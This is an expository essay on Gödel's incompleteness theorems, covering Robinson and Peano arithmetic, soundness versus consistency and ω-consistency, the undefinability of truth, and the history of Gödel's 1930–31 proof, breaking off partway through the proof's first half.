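# Provability and truth in formal systems: how Gödel's theorem does without soundness, and what this means for systems that assess themselves

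## Proof, truth and the conditions a formal system can meet

Kurt Gödel published his two incompleteness theorems in 1931. They concern formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules in which a machine could check every proof. The first theorem, in the modern form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, is that every consistent formal system with enough elementary arithmetic has a sentence in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that no such system can prove its own consistency.

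Both theorems are about provability, but Gödel opened his paper with a sketch that assumes every formula the system proves is true. His full proof assumes less. Explaining the difference requires exact notions of proof and truth, and a way to compare them.

### Formal systems and the numbers they describe

A formal system, or theory, consists of a language, a set of axioms and rules of inference, all specified so exactly that a computer can check whether a given text is a proof. A proof is a finite list of formulas. Each formula is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by one of the rules, and the last is the theorem. T ⊢ A means that the theory T has a proof ending in A. A theory may have infinitely many axioms, as long as a program can decide whether any given formula is one of them.

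A program can run through all finite texts in order, check each one and print the last line of every proof it finds, so it eventually prints every theorem of T. But if A is not a theorem, the search for a proof of A never ends, and the definition of a formal system gives no general way to know this in advance.

A theory T decides a sentence if it proves either the sentence or its negation. T is complete if it decides every sentence of its language. Logicians call a sentence undecidable in T if T does not decide it.

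Besides the usual signs of logic, the language of arithmetic has the symbols 0, S, +, × and <. These have no meaning until an interpretation fixes which objects the variables range over and what each symbol stands for. The standard interpretation, or standard model, takes the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on as the objects and reads S as "plus one" and the other symbols in the familiar way. Under it, the sentence ∀x∃y(x = y + y) means that every number is even, which is false. If the variables range over the non-negative real numbers instead, the same sentence is true. "True", with no interpretation named, means true in the standard model, where every sentence of the language is either true or false.

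Two theories in this language matter most. The weaker is Robinson arithmetic, or Q, after the logician Raphael Robinson. Heck (2022), in *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems*, gives it eight axioms, which hold for all x and y:

- Q1: Sx ≠ 0
- Q2: if Sx = Sy, then x = y
- Q3: x + 0 = x
- Q4: x + Sy = S(x + y)
- Q5: x × 0 = 0
- Q6: x × Sy = (x × y) + x
- Q7: if x ≠ 0, then x = Sy for some y
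- Q8: x < y if and only if y = Sz + x for some z

These axioms are enough for calculation. The numeral for a number n is 0 with n copies of S in front of it, so 2 + 1 = 3 becomes SS0 + S0 = SSS0. By Q4 the left side equals S(SS0 + 0), and by Q3 that is SSS0. Any other sum or product works out the same way, with more steps.

Q can prove every numerical instance of a generalization without proving the generalization itself. For each numeral n, it proves n ≠ Sn, but it does not prove ∀x(x ≠ Sx), the statement that no number is its own successor. Heck shows this with a structure that contains the natural numbers and one further object, Augustus Caesar, who is his own successor. Any sum or product involving Caesar is Caesar, except that a product of Caesar and 0 is 0. All eight axioms of Q hold in this structure, but ∀x(x ≠ Sx) does not. Since the rules of logic preserve truth under every interpretation,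 a theorem of Q must hold in every structure where the axioms hold, so ∀x(x ≠ Sx) is not a theorem. Similarly, Q proves n + m = m + n for every pair of numerals, but not that addition is commutative.

The stronger theory, Peano arithmetic or PA, closes such gaps by adding induction. For every formula A(x) it has the axiom

A(0) ∧ ∀x(A(x) → A(Sx)) → ∀xA(x).

Induction makes ∀x(x ≠ Sx) easy to prove. Q1 gives the base case, 0 ≠ S0, and Q2 gives the step from x ≠ Sx to Sx ≠ SSx. All axioms of Q and of PA are true in the standard model.

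### Soundness and consistency

A theory is sound if every sentence it proves is true. It is consistent if it never proves both a sentence A and its negation ¬A.

Soundness implies consistency. Exactly one of A and ¬A is true, so a theory that proved both would prove something false and would not be sound.

The converse fails, and Caesar supplies the counterexample. Add to Q the axiom ∃x(x = Sx). The new theory is consistent, since all its axioms hold in the structure with Caesar, where no sentence holds together with its negation. But it is not sound: no natural number is its own successor, so its new axiom is false. (It also proves n ≠ Sn for each numeral n, which is the kind of clash that ω-consistency, the condition in Gödel's full proof, rules out.)

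Only the definition of soundness mentions an interpretation. To apply it, one has to know what the symbols stand for and which sentences are true under that reading. Consistency is defined entirely in terms of symbols and lists of symbols. Someone who attached no meaning to the formulas could still recognize a proof of A and a proof of ¬A, and report the theory as inconsistent. No such search could confirm that a theory is consistent, since it would never finish. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* adds a practical reason for preferring notions like consistency: to study soundness, one must specify the intended interpretation independently of the axioms, so that the axioms can be compared with it.

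In ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything, so an inconsistent theory proves every sentence of its language and is trivially complete. A theory is therefore consistent if there is even one sentence it does not prove.

The word "sound" has a second use, which can mislead. Logicians call a set of logical rules sound when the rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, whatever the interpretation. Q with the false axiom ∃x(x = Sx) added still has sound rules in this sense, because the falsehood comes from the axiom and not from the rules.

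### Sentences and proofs as numbers

The variables of arithmetic range over numbers, not sentences or proofs, so Gödel coded sentences and proofs as numbers. Heck's version of the code uses hexadecimal notation, which has sixteen digits, 0 to 9 and a to f. Fifteen symbols are enough to write all of arithmetic, so each gets a digit from 1 to f, and the digit 0 serves as a separator. The symbol 0 has the digit b and the equals sign has f, so the sentence 0 = 0 has the code bfb, which is 3067 in decimal. The sentence ∀x(x = x) has the code 4919f92, and the two-line list with ∀x(x = x) first and 0 = 0 second has the code 4919f920bfb. In a system that counts ∀x(x = x) among its logical axioms, this last number codes a proof of 0 = 0.

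Gödel used exponents of prime numbers instead. The choice hardly matters, as long as a program can convert expressions to numbers and back. The notation ⌜A⌝ stands for the numeral of the code of A, so ⌜0 = 0⌝ is 3067 copies of S followed by 0.

Checking a proof is a computation, and under the code it becomes a computation on numbers. Q, for all its weakness, can reproduce every such computation. For each formal system T there is accordingly an arithmetical formula Prf_T(y,x), with the meaning "y codes a proof in T of the sentence with code x", for which two things hold:

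- if n codes a proof of A in T, then Q ⊢ Prf_T(n,⌜A⌝);
- if n does not code a proof of A in T, then Q ⊢ ¬Prf_T(n,⌜A⌝).

We can define two more formulas using Prf_T. Pr_T(x) is ∃y Prf_T(y,x) and expresses that T proves the sentence with code x. Con_T is ¬Pr_T(⌜0 = 1⌝) and expresses that T is consistent. One unprovable sentence is enough for consistency, for the reason already given, and 0 = 1 is a convenient choice because Q proves 0 ≠ 1, so any theory that contains Q and also proves 0 = 1 is inconsistent.

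Provability and unprovability behave differently under this translation. If T proves A, the code of the proof is a definite number n, so Q proves Prf_T(n,⌜A⌝) and therefore Pr_T(⌜A⌝). If T does not prove A, then Q proves ¬Prf_T(0,⌜A⌝), ¬Prf_T(1,⌜A⌝) and so on for every numeral, but it does not follow that Q, or T, proves the general statement ¬Pr_T(⌜A⌝). The Caesar example showed the same gap between proving every single case and proving the generalization, and much of Gödel's 1931 work depends on it.

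### The diagonal lemma

The remaining tool produces sentences equivalent to statements about their own codes. Let T be a theory that contains Q, and let A(x) be a formula in which x is the only free variable, meaning the only one that no quantifier governs. Then there is a sentence D such that

T ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains the construction with an example in English. The diagonalization of a predicate is the result of applying the predicate to its own quotation. For example, the diagonalization of "is English" is the sentence "'is English' is English". For the predicate "has a diagonalization that is long", the diagonalization is "'has a diagonalization that is long' has a diagonalization that is long". This sentence attributes a long diagonalization to the predicate it quotes, and that diagonalization is the sentence itself. The sentence is therefore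 true exactly if it is long, and it refers to itself without using a word like "this".

In arithmetic, the diagonalization of a formula B(x) is the sentence ∃x(x = ⌜B⌝ ∧ B(x)), which is logically equivalent to B(⌜B⌝). A program can compute its code from the code of B, so there is a formula DIAG(x,y) for the relation between the two codes. Heck passes on a remark of the logician George Boolos that a graduate student of his once wrote this formula out in full and needed about six pages. Given A(x), let F(x) be the formula

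∃y(DIAG(x,y) ∧ A(y)),

and let D be the diagonalization of F. By logic, D is equivalent to F(⌜F⌝), that is, to ∃y(DIAG(⌜F⌝,y) ∧ A(y)). But T proves that exactly one y satisfies DIAG(⌜F⌝,y), namely the code of the diagonalization of F, which is ⌜D⌝. So T proves that D is equivalent to A(⌜D⌝).

People often paraphrase the result as "D says of itself that it has the property A". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against relying on this phrase, because the lemma gives only an equivalence that T can prove, and equivalent sentences can differ in meaning. The lemma also has a version about truth, in which D is true in the standard model if and only if A(⌜D⌝) is. This version does not depend on what T can prove.

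### Σ₁ and Π₁ sentences

How hard a sentence is to establish depends a good deal on its quantifiers. A quantifier is bounded if it ranges only over numbers below some given value, as in "for all x < 100". If all of a sentence's quantifiers are bounded, a computer can settle it by checking finitely many cases. Logicians call formulas with only bounded quantifiers Δ₀.

A Σ₁ sentence has one or more unbounded "there is" quantifiers in front of a Δ₀ formula. An example is

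∃x∃y(0 < y ∧ x × x = 61 × y × y + 1).

It is true, but a search has to go through many values to confirm it, since the smallest x that works is 1,766,319,049. A Π₁ sentence begins with unbounded "for all" quantifiers, like ∀x(x ≠ Sx). A search can find a counterexample to such a sentence if one exists, but otherwise it never finishes.

In the same way, putting existential quantifiers in front of a Πₙ formula gives a Σₙ₊₁ formula, and putting universal quantifiers in front of a Σₙ formula gives a Πₙ₊₁ formula. For example, "For every number there is a larger prime" is Π₂. The negation of a Σₙ sentence is equivalent to a Πₙ sentence, and vice versa. With a suitable choice of Prf_T, the sentence Pr_T(⌜A⌝) is Σ₁ and Con_T is equivalent to a Π₁ sentence.

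Q proves every true Σ₁ sentence, a property called Σ₁-completeness. The Open Logic Project's *Σ1 completeness* proves this in steps. Q proves the value of any term without variables, so it proves the true equations and inequalities between such terms and disproves the false ones. For each number k, Q also proves that whatever is less than k is one of 0, 1, …, k − 1. A bounded quantifier can therefore be replaced by finitely many statements joined by "and" or "or", so Q proves every true Δ₀ sentence and disproves every false one. If ∃xA(x) is true, where A is Δ₀, then A(n) is true for some number n. Q proves A(n), and ∃xA(x) follows by logic. The proof for the example above would contain numerals with more than a billion copies of S, which is allowed because a proof only has to be finite.

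Q does not prove every true Π₁ sentence. For example, it does not prove ∀x(x ≠ Sx), although PA does. If PA is consistent, there are other true Π₁ sentences that it does not prove either. The first incompleteness theorem establishes, among other things, that every consistent formal system containing Q leaves some true Π₁ sentences unproved.

Σ₁-completeness also implies that every Π₁ theorem of a consistent theory containing Q is true. Suppose a theory T contains Q and proves a false Π₁ sentence. The negation of that sentence is equivalent to a true Σ₁ sentence, so Q proves the negation, and T is inconsistent. Consistency does not guarantee that Σ₁ theorems are true. For example, Q with the axiom ∃x(x = Sx) is consistent, but that axiom is a false Σ₁ sentence.

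Soundness is therefore a stronger condition than consistency, and other conditions can fall between them. Which of these conditions must a system meet before we can conclude that it leaves some sentence undecided, and which can it prove that it meets?

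## Gödel's first argument and why he removed truth from it, 1930–1931

Gödel's first proof of incompleteness applied only to sound systems. He found it in the summer of 1930, while working on a problem posed by the mathematician David Hilbert.

### The consistency of analysis

In 1921 Hilbert proposed a new foundation for mathematics. As Zach explains in *Kurt Gödel, ‘Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme’*, Hilbert planned to formalize all of mathematics and then prove the resulting system consistent. He wanted this proof to be finitary, using only concrete finite objects, such as lists of symbols, and operations that someone could actually carry out on them. One important system to prove consistent was analysis, the theory of the real numbers.

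The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* (2007) quotes an account of the discovery that Gödel later wrote for the logician Hao Wang. Gödel found it "mysterious" that Hilbert wanted to prove the consistency of analysis directly by finitary methods. He saw two separate tasks, proving the consistency of number theory by finitary means and proving that of analysis by means of number theory. He began with the second, which logicians call a relative consistency proof because it shows only that analysis is consistent if number theory is.

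Gödel's idea was to replace real numbers with formulas of arithmetic. A set of natural numbers determines a real number between 0 and 1, for instance by giving the places where its binary expansion has a 1. A formula A(x) determines the set of numbers n for which A(n) is true. A statement about all real numbers then becomes a statement about all formulas with one free variable, and "n belongs to the set" becomes "A(n) is true", where A may be any such formula. Codes make it possible to refer to formulas in arithmetic, but expressing "A(n) is true" for a variable A also requires an arithmetical formula for truth, and Gödel soon discovered that none exists.

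Unlike truth, provability can be expressed by a formula, Pr_T. In 1964 Gödel wrote to Jean van Heijenoort, who had translated the 1931 paper into English, that the attempted consistency proof had "forced a comparison of the two". Juliette Kennedy's book *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* quotes the letter.

These are recollections from decades later, and Gödel's shorthand notebooks from 1930 suggest that other ideas also played a part. Von Plato (2020), in *Can Mathematics Be Proved Consistent?*, translates the notebooks and adds evidence from library slips. On 13 May 1930 Gödel borrowed a paper in which the logician Thoralf Skolem observed that one can list all propositions about natural numbers in a single sequence, but not all properties of natural numbers. Von Plato conjectures that this led Gödel to a diagonal argument. The argument lists all formulas with one free variable and defines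 D as the set of numbers n that do not belong to the set determined by the n-th formula. D differs from every set on the list, so no formula determines it. As in the argument Gödel recalled, the obstacle is truth. Arithmetic cannot express the definition of D because "n does not belong to the set determined by the n-th formula" means that a certain sentence is not true, and arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences.

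### The undefinability of truth

A formula A(x) defines a set of numbers if A(n) is true for every n in the set and false for every other n. The undefinability theorem is that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of codes of true arithmetical sentences.

The proof uses the diagonal lemma in its version about truth. Suppose there were a formula θ(x) such that, for every sentence A,

θ(⌜A⌝) is true if and only if A is true.

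The lemma, applied to ¬θ(x), gives a sentence D such that

D is true if and only if ¬θ(⌜D⌝) is true.

If D is true, then ¬θ(⌜D⌝) is true, so θ(⌜D⌝) is false, and by the assumption about θ, D is not true. If D is false, then θ(⌜D⌝) is false, so ¬θ(⌜D⌝) is true, and therefore D is true. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such θ exists. D would have been an arithmetical version of the liar sentence, "This sentence is false".

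Arithmetical truth can still be defined in a richer language. In a letter of 2 April 1931 to Paul Bernays, Hilbert's collaborator, Gödel defined it step by step. A negation ¬A is true if A is not, a disjunction is true if at least one of its parts is, and ∀xA(x) is true if A(n) is true for every number n. Together with a rule for equations, these clauses fix the truth value of every arithmetical sentence. But each clause defines the truth of one sentence in terms of the truth of others, and the clause for ∀ involves infinitely many. Combining the clauses into a single formula requires variables for sets of numbers, which the language of arithmetic lacks.

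Incompleteness now follows by a short argument that Kennedy presents as the first version of Gödel's theorem. Let T be a formal system for arithmetic. The formula Pr_T(x) defines the set of codes of theorems of T, but no formula defines the set of codes of true sentences. The two sets therefore differ, whether or not T is sound, so either T proves some false sentence or it fails to prove some true one. If T is sound, it proves nothing false, so there is a true sentence A that T does not prove. Since ¬A is false, T does not prove ¬A either, so A is undecidable in T.

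Gödel pointed out to Wang that this argument gives no individual example of an undecidable sentence. Replacing θ with Pr_T produces one. The lemma then gives a sentence D that is true if and only if T does not prove D. If T proved D, D would be false and T would not be sound. So if T is sound, it does not prove D. This makes D true and ¬D false, so T does not prove ¬D either.

The undefinability theorem is usually named after the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who published it in 1933. Who first thought of defining truth exactly is a separate question from who first proved that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. Tarski lectured in Vienna in February 1930, and Gödel attended and talked with him. Gödel wrote in his notebooks that Tarski had arrived at the idea of defining a "true proposition" independently, a word he chose after crossing out "simultaneously". He told Bernays much the same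 in 1931.

Gödel seems to have reached the undefinability of truth before Tarski. Tarski presented his work on truth in Warsaw in March 1931, but he later explained in a footnote that he had offered only conjectures on undefinability at the time, based partly on his own research and partly on a short note Gödel had published in October 1930. Kennedy concludes that Gödel already had the theorem in some form in 1930. Gödel did not publish it, however, and Tarski made it part of a general theory of truth. In his 1952 textbook, Andrzej Mostowski also credited Tarski with the idea of proving incompleteness by way of truth, but von Plato points out that Gödel's notebooks of 1930 contain it.

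### The sketch in the 1931 paper

The published paper, *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems*, contains neither the undefinability theorem nor the comparison between the set of true sentences and the set of provable ones. In its first section, Gödel sketches a different argument, about PM, the system of Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. PM has variables for numbers, for classes of numbers, for classes of such classes and so on.

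Gödel arranges the formulas of PM that have one free number variable in a sequence and calls the n-th of them R(n). He writes [R(n); n] for the sentence that results from R(n) when the numeral for n replaces the variable. He then defines a class K of numbers:

n belongs to K if and only if PM does not prove [R(n); n].

PM has the means to express everything in this definition, so some formula S with one free variable defines K. Since S is itself a formula with one free number variable, it occurs somewhere in the sequence, say at place q, and S is the same formula as R(q). The sentence [R(q); q] is therefore true if and only if q belongs to K, that is, if and only if PM does not prove [R(q); q]. Gödel shows as follows that PM does not decide it:

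1. Suppose PM proves [R(q); q].
2. Then [R(q); q] is true. *This step uses soundness, and Gödel states it openly.*
3. So q belongs to K, and by the definition of K, PM does not prove [R(q); q]. This contradicts line 1.
4. Suppose instead that PM proves the negation of [R(q); q].
5. Then the negation is true, so q does not belong to K. *This step also uses soundness, but Gödel does not mention it.*
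6. By the definition of K, PM proves [R(q); q].
7. PM then proves a sentence together with its negation, which is impossible. *This step uses consistency, which follows from soundness.*

The argument thus needs soundness only for [R(q); q] and its negation. In line 2, consistency would be enough, because [R(q); q] is equivalent to a Π₁ sentence and a consistent system with enough arithmetic proves no false Π₁ sentence. The negation in line 5 is equivalent to a Σ₁ sentence, and a consistent system can prove false Σ₁ sentences. Without soundness, therefore, line 5 needs a new justification.

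Gödel describes [R(q); q] as a proposition that asserts its own unprovability, and he compares it to the liar paradox. He adds in a footnote that it is not circular. The sentence is about a definite formula, obtained from the q-th formula by a definite substitution, and it turns out only afterwards that this formula is the sentence itself. He also remarks that the sentence is true because it is unprovable, though later authors asked what this remark assumes.

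Ernst Zermelo, who had given set theory its first axioms, doubted the proof, and in 1931 Gödel explained to him why one cannot leave the word "provable" out of the definition of K. The expression "[R(n); n]" is a name for a formula, like "the first formula of that book", so a negation sign in front of it means nothing. One has to add a predicate to the name to get an assertion that can be negated. With "is provable" as the predicate, the result is Gödel's K, which PM can define, but with "is true" it would be a class that PM cannot define, by the liar argument.

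According to Gödel, the sketch works for every formal system that meets two requirements. The system must be able to express the concepts the argument uses, in particular "provable formula", and every formula it proves must be true under the intended interpretation. He then says that the exact proof will replace the second requirement with "a purely formal and much weaker one", which is ω-consistency.

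### Why Gödel avoided truth

Gödel's notebooks show roughly when he changed to a purely formal assumption, though he does not explain in the paper why it would be preferable. Up to early September 1930 he planned to define truth for the propositions of PM and then prove by induction that "each provable proposition is true". He used set theory for this without hesitation. From 5 to 7 September he attended a conference in Königsberg, where he announced that PM is incomplete. John von Neumann, who had lectured there on Hilbert's approach, was immediately interested, and the two talked again in Berlin a few days later. Von Plato finds that the truth definition disappears from the drafts after this trip, and he considers this the clearest break in the notebooks. The journal received the finished paper on 17 November.

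Von Plato goes further and claims that even the intuitive notion of correctness vanishes from the notes. This slightly overstates the outcome, since Gödel rewrote the proof but the published introduction still requires that provable formulas be correct. The formal condition was also not new in September, as it already appears in a draft from before Königsberg under the name ℵ₀-consistency.

Gödel gave his reasons much later, in an unsent reply to a graduate student named Balas. In a passage he crossed out, he blamed two philosophical prejudices of the time. Everyone assumed that a consistency proof had to be finitary, so nobody was looking for a relative one. The idea of an objective mathematical truth, distinct from provability, was also "viewed with greatest suspicion and widely rejected as meaningless".

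The Hilbert school would have objected to truth because the truth of ∀xA(x) depends on infinitely many cases, more than any calculation can go through. Someone who accepted only finitary reasoning could have dismissed a proof that assumes all theorems of PM are true, and blamed the concept of truth for its surprising conclusion. This objection does not apply to Gödel's final proof, which, as he points out in the paper, is constructive. Truth was also suspect outside the Hilbert school. The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whose meetings Gödel had attended as a student, campaigned against the notion, and Tarski met with strong opposition when he presented his results in 1935.

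In a letter to Wang in 1967, Gödel described another case of the same prejudice. He thought the completeness theorem for first-order logic, which he had proved in his dissertation, followed almost trivially from a paper that Skolem had published in 1923. Yet neither Skolem nor anyone else had drawn the conclusion, and Gödel believed this was because logicians lacked the right attitude toward non-finitary reasoning.

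Solomon Feferman, who edited Gödel's collected works, thought the crossed-out passage reveals the real motive. On his reading, which Kennedy quotes at length, Gödel was deeply convinced that mathematical truth is objective but feared that logicians under Hilbert's influence would reject any work that assumed it. Gödel also wanted to state his results for the systems that attracted the most attention, such as PM and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. Truth would be even more suspect in a theory of infinite sets than in arithmetic, so it was safer to make no result depend on it.

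Kennedy raises another possibility, which she calls rather remote, that Gödel himself may have had doubts about truth. In a 1933 lecture in Cambridge, Massachusetts, he said that the axioms of set theory, understood as meaningful statements, presuppose "a kind of Platonism, which cannot satisfy any critical mind". This does not fit well with what he said later. In the 1967 letter he called his objectivist view of mathematics fundamental to his work in logic, and in three unsent replies to a questionnaire, drafted in 1974, he traced this view back to his student days. Davis (2005) discusses both statements in *What did Gödel Believe and When did He believe It?*.

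The lecture is a good reason not to rely entirely on Gödel's memory of his early convictions. It is weaker evidence about the 1931 paper, because he gave it three years after changing the proof and was speaking about sets, not arithmetic. He also kept working with the concept of truth during these years. He defined it in the letter to Bernays in 1931, promised the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in September 1932 that a second part of the paper, which never appeared, would define "true", and included the argument from undefinability in lectures at Princeton in 1934. He would hardly have planned to publish a definition of a concept he considered illegitimate, which supports Feferman's view that he avoided truth because of how others would react. It is less certain whether he already believed in 1930 that mathematical truth is objective, since one can define and use a concept of truth without holding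 that belief.

### A theorem about more systems

Gödel also called the new assumption "much weaker". This is a mathematical advantage, independent of philosophy, because a theorem with a weaker assumption applies to more systems. The argument from truth gives no undecidable sentence for an unsound system, because the difference between its theorems and the true sentences might consist entirely of false theorems. The modern form of the first theorem assumes only consistency, so it covers systems that the argument from truth does not, such as Q with the false axiom ∃x(x = Sx) added.

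The argument from truth applies more widely in one respect, because it works even when no computer can check proofs, as long as some arithmetical formula defines the set of theorems. For example, adding every true Π₁ sentence to PA as an axiom gives a theory that is not a formal system, since no program can decide which sentences are axioms. But an arithmetical formula does define its set of theorems, and all of them are true, so the theory leaves some sentence undecided.

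For formal systems, however, the weaker assumption is better, especially for strong theories. Gödel states at the beginning of the paper that his result holds for Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory as well as for PM. To apply the argument from truth to set theory, one must accept that all the theory's theorems about numbers are true, including those whose proofs rely on very large infinite sets. Many mathematicians of the time were unwilling to accept this, and some doubted that statements about such sets have a truth value. They could still understand a condition that concerns only which formulas a system proves, and ask what follows if the system meets it.

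## The published proof: ω-consistency in place of soundness, 1931

Gödel's full proof replaces soundness with ω-consistency. A theory T is ω-consistent if there is no formula A(x) for which T proves ∃xA(x) and also proves ¬A(0), ¬A(S0), ¬A(SS0) and so on for every numeral. The letter ω is the usual symbol for the sequence of natural numbers. An ω-inconsistent theory proves that some number has a certain property and also proves, for each number separately, that it does not have that property.

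Such a theory need not contradict itself. A proof is finite, so it can use only finitely many of the theorems ¬A(n), and some larger number might still satisfy A. T would be inconsistent if it also proved ∀x¬A(x), but a theory can prove every instance without proving the generalization, as the Caesar example showed.

Gödel defines ω-consistency using "for all". T is ω-consistent if there is no formula B(x) for which T proves B(n) for every numeral n and also proves ¬∀xB(x). Taking B(x) to be ¬A(x) shows that the two versions are equivalent.

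### In what sense the condition is purely formal

Like consistency, ω-consistency is defined entirely in terms of strings of symbols, regardless of what the symbols mean. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite makes this point about the whole proof in his introduction to an English translation of Gödel's paper. He describes the formal system as a calculus that produces strings from other strings, and adds that any actual interpretation "is irrelevant to the argument".

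ω-consistency is nevertheless less concrete than consistency. Two proofs are enough to show that a theory is inconsistent. To show that it is ω-inconsistent, one needs a proof for every numeral, and since nobody can write down infinitely many proofs, one needs a general argument that they all exist.

Arithmetic can still express ω-consistency. Salehi (2022), in *On Gödel's "Much Weaker" Assumption*, writes it out for a theory T using only the formula Pr_T. The condition that T proves ¬∀xB(x) and also proves B(n) for every n is a Π₂ condition on the code of B. The claim that no formula B meets it is therefore a Π₃ sentence, whereas Con_T is Π₁. No arithmetical formula defines soundness for all theories. A theory whose only axiom is A is sound exactly if A is true, so such a formula would also define truth, which the undefinability theorem rules out.

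The logician Craig Smoryński called ω-consistency a semantic notion, and a pointless one. Salehi concedes that logicians could do without it but denies that it is semantic, meaning a matter of interpretations. A theory is consistent if and only if its axioms hold in at least one structure. Salehi shows that there is no class of structures such that a theory is ω-consistent if and only if its axioms hold in some member of that class.

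### Between soundness and consistency

Every sound theory is ω-consistent. Suppose T is sound and proves ∃xA(x). This sentence is true, so A(n) is true for some number n. Then ¬A(n) is false, so T does not prove it.

Every ω-consistent theory is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including ∃xA(x) and all the sentences ¬A(n) for any formula A(x) whatever.

A small addition to Q shows that consistency does not imply ω-consistency. Let the new axiom be

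∃x(0 + x ≠ x).

Q proves 0 + n = n for every numeral n, by the same kind of calculation as for 2 + 1 = 3. If A(x) is the formula 0 + x ≠ x, the enlarged theory proves ∃xA(x) and refutes A(n) for each numeral n, so it is ω-inconsistent.

To show that it is consistent, we need a structure in which all its axioms hold. The structure must contain something besides the natural numbers, but one extra object c is not enough. By Q7, c would be the successor of something, and since the successor of a number is a number, c would be its own successor. By Q4, 0 + c = 0 + Sc = S(0 + c), so 0 + c would also be its own successor. Since c is the only such object, 0 + c = c. This happens in the structure with Augustus Caesar and in the one in nLab's *Robinson arithmetic*, where the extra object is ∞ and 0 + ∞ = ∞.

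Two extra objects, a and b, are enough. The Open Logic Project's *Models of Q* makes each of them its own successor and has them trade places in addition. In this table, n and m are natural numbers, and the row gives the left-hand term:

| + | m | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| **n** | n + m | b | a |
| **a** | a | b | a |
| **b** | b | b | a |

The Open Logic Project leaves multiplication as an exercise. One solution is:

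| × | 0 | m > 0 | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **n** | 0 | n × m | a | b |
| **a** | 0 | b | b | b |
| **b** | 0 | a | a | a |

The axioms hold for the natural numbers as usual, so only cases with a or b need checking:

- Q1, Q2 and Q7 hold because a and b are each their own successor and nothing else's.
- Q3 holds because a + 0 = a and b + 0 = b.
- Q4 requires x + Sy = S(x + y). If y is a, both sides are b, whatever x is. If y is b, both sides are a. If y is a number and x is a or b, both sides are x.
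- Q5 holds by the first column of the second table.
- Q6 requires x × Sy = (x × y) + x. If x is a, the left side is b, because Sy is never 0, and the right side is b, because adding a on the right always gives b. If x is b, both sides are a for the same reason. If x is a number and y is a or b, both sides are y.
- Q8 holds if we let x < y mean that y = Sz + x for some z in the structure.

The new axiom holds in this structure because 0 + a is b, which is not a. The other axioms hold too, so the enlarged theory is consistent. The structure also shows that Q does not prove that addition is commutative, since a + 0 = a but 0 + a = b.

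### The role of induction

The same axiom would make PA inconsistent, because PA proves ∀x(0 + x = x) by induction. Q proves both steps of that induction: 0 + 0 = 0, and if 0 + x = x, then 0 + Sx = S(0 + x) = Sx. But it lacks the induction axiom that leads from these steps to the generalization. Over Q, the new axiom is therefore equivalent to the negation of that induction axiom.

Salehi points out that adding the negation of any induction axiom to a theory makes it ω-inconsistent. The negation of the axiom for B(x) implies B(0), ∀x(B(x) → B(Sx)) and ¬∀xB(x). From the first two, the theory proves B(0), B(S0), B(SS0) and so on, but it also proves ¬∀xB(x).

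Combined with a lemma of the philosopher Daniel Isaacson, this has a consequence for every ω-consistent theory. The lemma is that if T is ω-consistent and C is any sentence, then at least one of T + C and T + ¬C is ω-consistent as well. Suppose neither were. Then T + C would prove ∃xA(x) and refute every A(n), and T + ¬C would do the same with some formula B(x). T alone would prove

∃x((C ∧ A(x)) ∨ (¬C ∧ B(x)))

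and refute every instance of it, so T would be ω-inconsistent. If C is an induction axiom, T + ¬C is ω-inconsistent, so T + C is ω-consistent. One can repeat this for any finite number of induction axioms, and a proof of a contradiction could not use more than finitely many. Every ω-consistent theory that contains Q is therefore consistent with the whole of PA.

### Gödel's system P

Gödel proved his theorem for a system he called P, which combines Peano's axioms for the natural numbers with the logic of *Principia Mathematica*. It has variables for numbers, for classes of numbers, for classes of those classes, and so on.

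Three axioms of P concern numbers: zero is not a successor, numbers with the same successor are equal, and induction holds. PA needs infinitely many induction axioms, one for each formula, but P needs only one, because it has variables for classes. The remaining axioms are those of logic and those stating that every formula determines a class and that classes with the same members are identical. The two rules of inference allow one to infer C from B and B → C, and ∀xB from B. The basic signs don't include addition and multiplication, because both can be defined in P. Gödel remarks that he could have done without even the Peano axioms, which serve only to simplify the proof.

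The seven signs 0, S, ¬, ∨, ∀, ( and ) have the code numbers 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13, and the number variables have the primes from 17 on. A string of signs numbered n₁, n₂, n₃, … has the code 2^n₁ × 3^n₂ × 5^n₃ × …. For example, the numeral S0 has the code 2³ × 3¹ = 24, and SS0 has the code 2³ × 3³ × 5¹ = 1080.

Gödel then defines 46 arithmetical relations and functions, each building on earlier ones, such as "x is a variable", "x is a formula" and "x is an axiom". The 45th is "x is a proof of y", and the 46th is "x is provable". He calls the first 45 recursive; logicians now call them primitive recursive. Their values can be computed step by step, with the value for k + 1 calculated from k and the value for k. He cannot call the 46th recursive, because the search for a proof has no upper limit.

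Theorem V of the paper connects these computations with P. For every recursive relation there is a formula of P such that, if the relation holds between given numbers, P proves the formula for their numerals, and if it does not, P proves the negation. Gödel only outlines the proof, which is by induction on the number of steps in the relation's definition.

Theorem V removes a second reference to meaning from the argument. The sketch also required the system to express concepts such as "provable formula", and what a formula expresses depends on its interpretation. The full proof instead requires P to correctly prove or refute each numerical instance of the formula for "x is a proof of y", whatever that formula expresses.

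Gödel could now construct his sentence without a general diagonal lemma. By Theorem V, P has a formula N(x,y) that represents the relation *x does not code a proof of the sentence that results when the numeral for y replaces the free variable in the formula with code y*. The formula ∀xN(x,y) has one free variable, y. Let p be its code, and let G be ∀xN(x,p). Then G is the sentence that results when the numeral for p replaces the free variable in the formula with code p, so N(x,p) represents "x does not code a proof of G". P therefore proves N(n,p) if n does not code a proof of G, and ¬N(n,p) if n does.

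### The two halves of the proof

The proof is easiest to follow in its general form. Let T be any formal system that contains Q, and let G be a Gödel sentence for T, so that

T ⊢ G ↔ ¬Pr_T(⌜G⌝).

*First half: if T is consistent, T does not prove G.* Suppose T proves G.

1. Some number n codes the proof, so T proves Prf_T(n,⌜G⌝).
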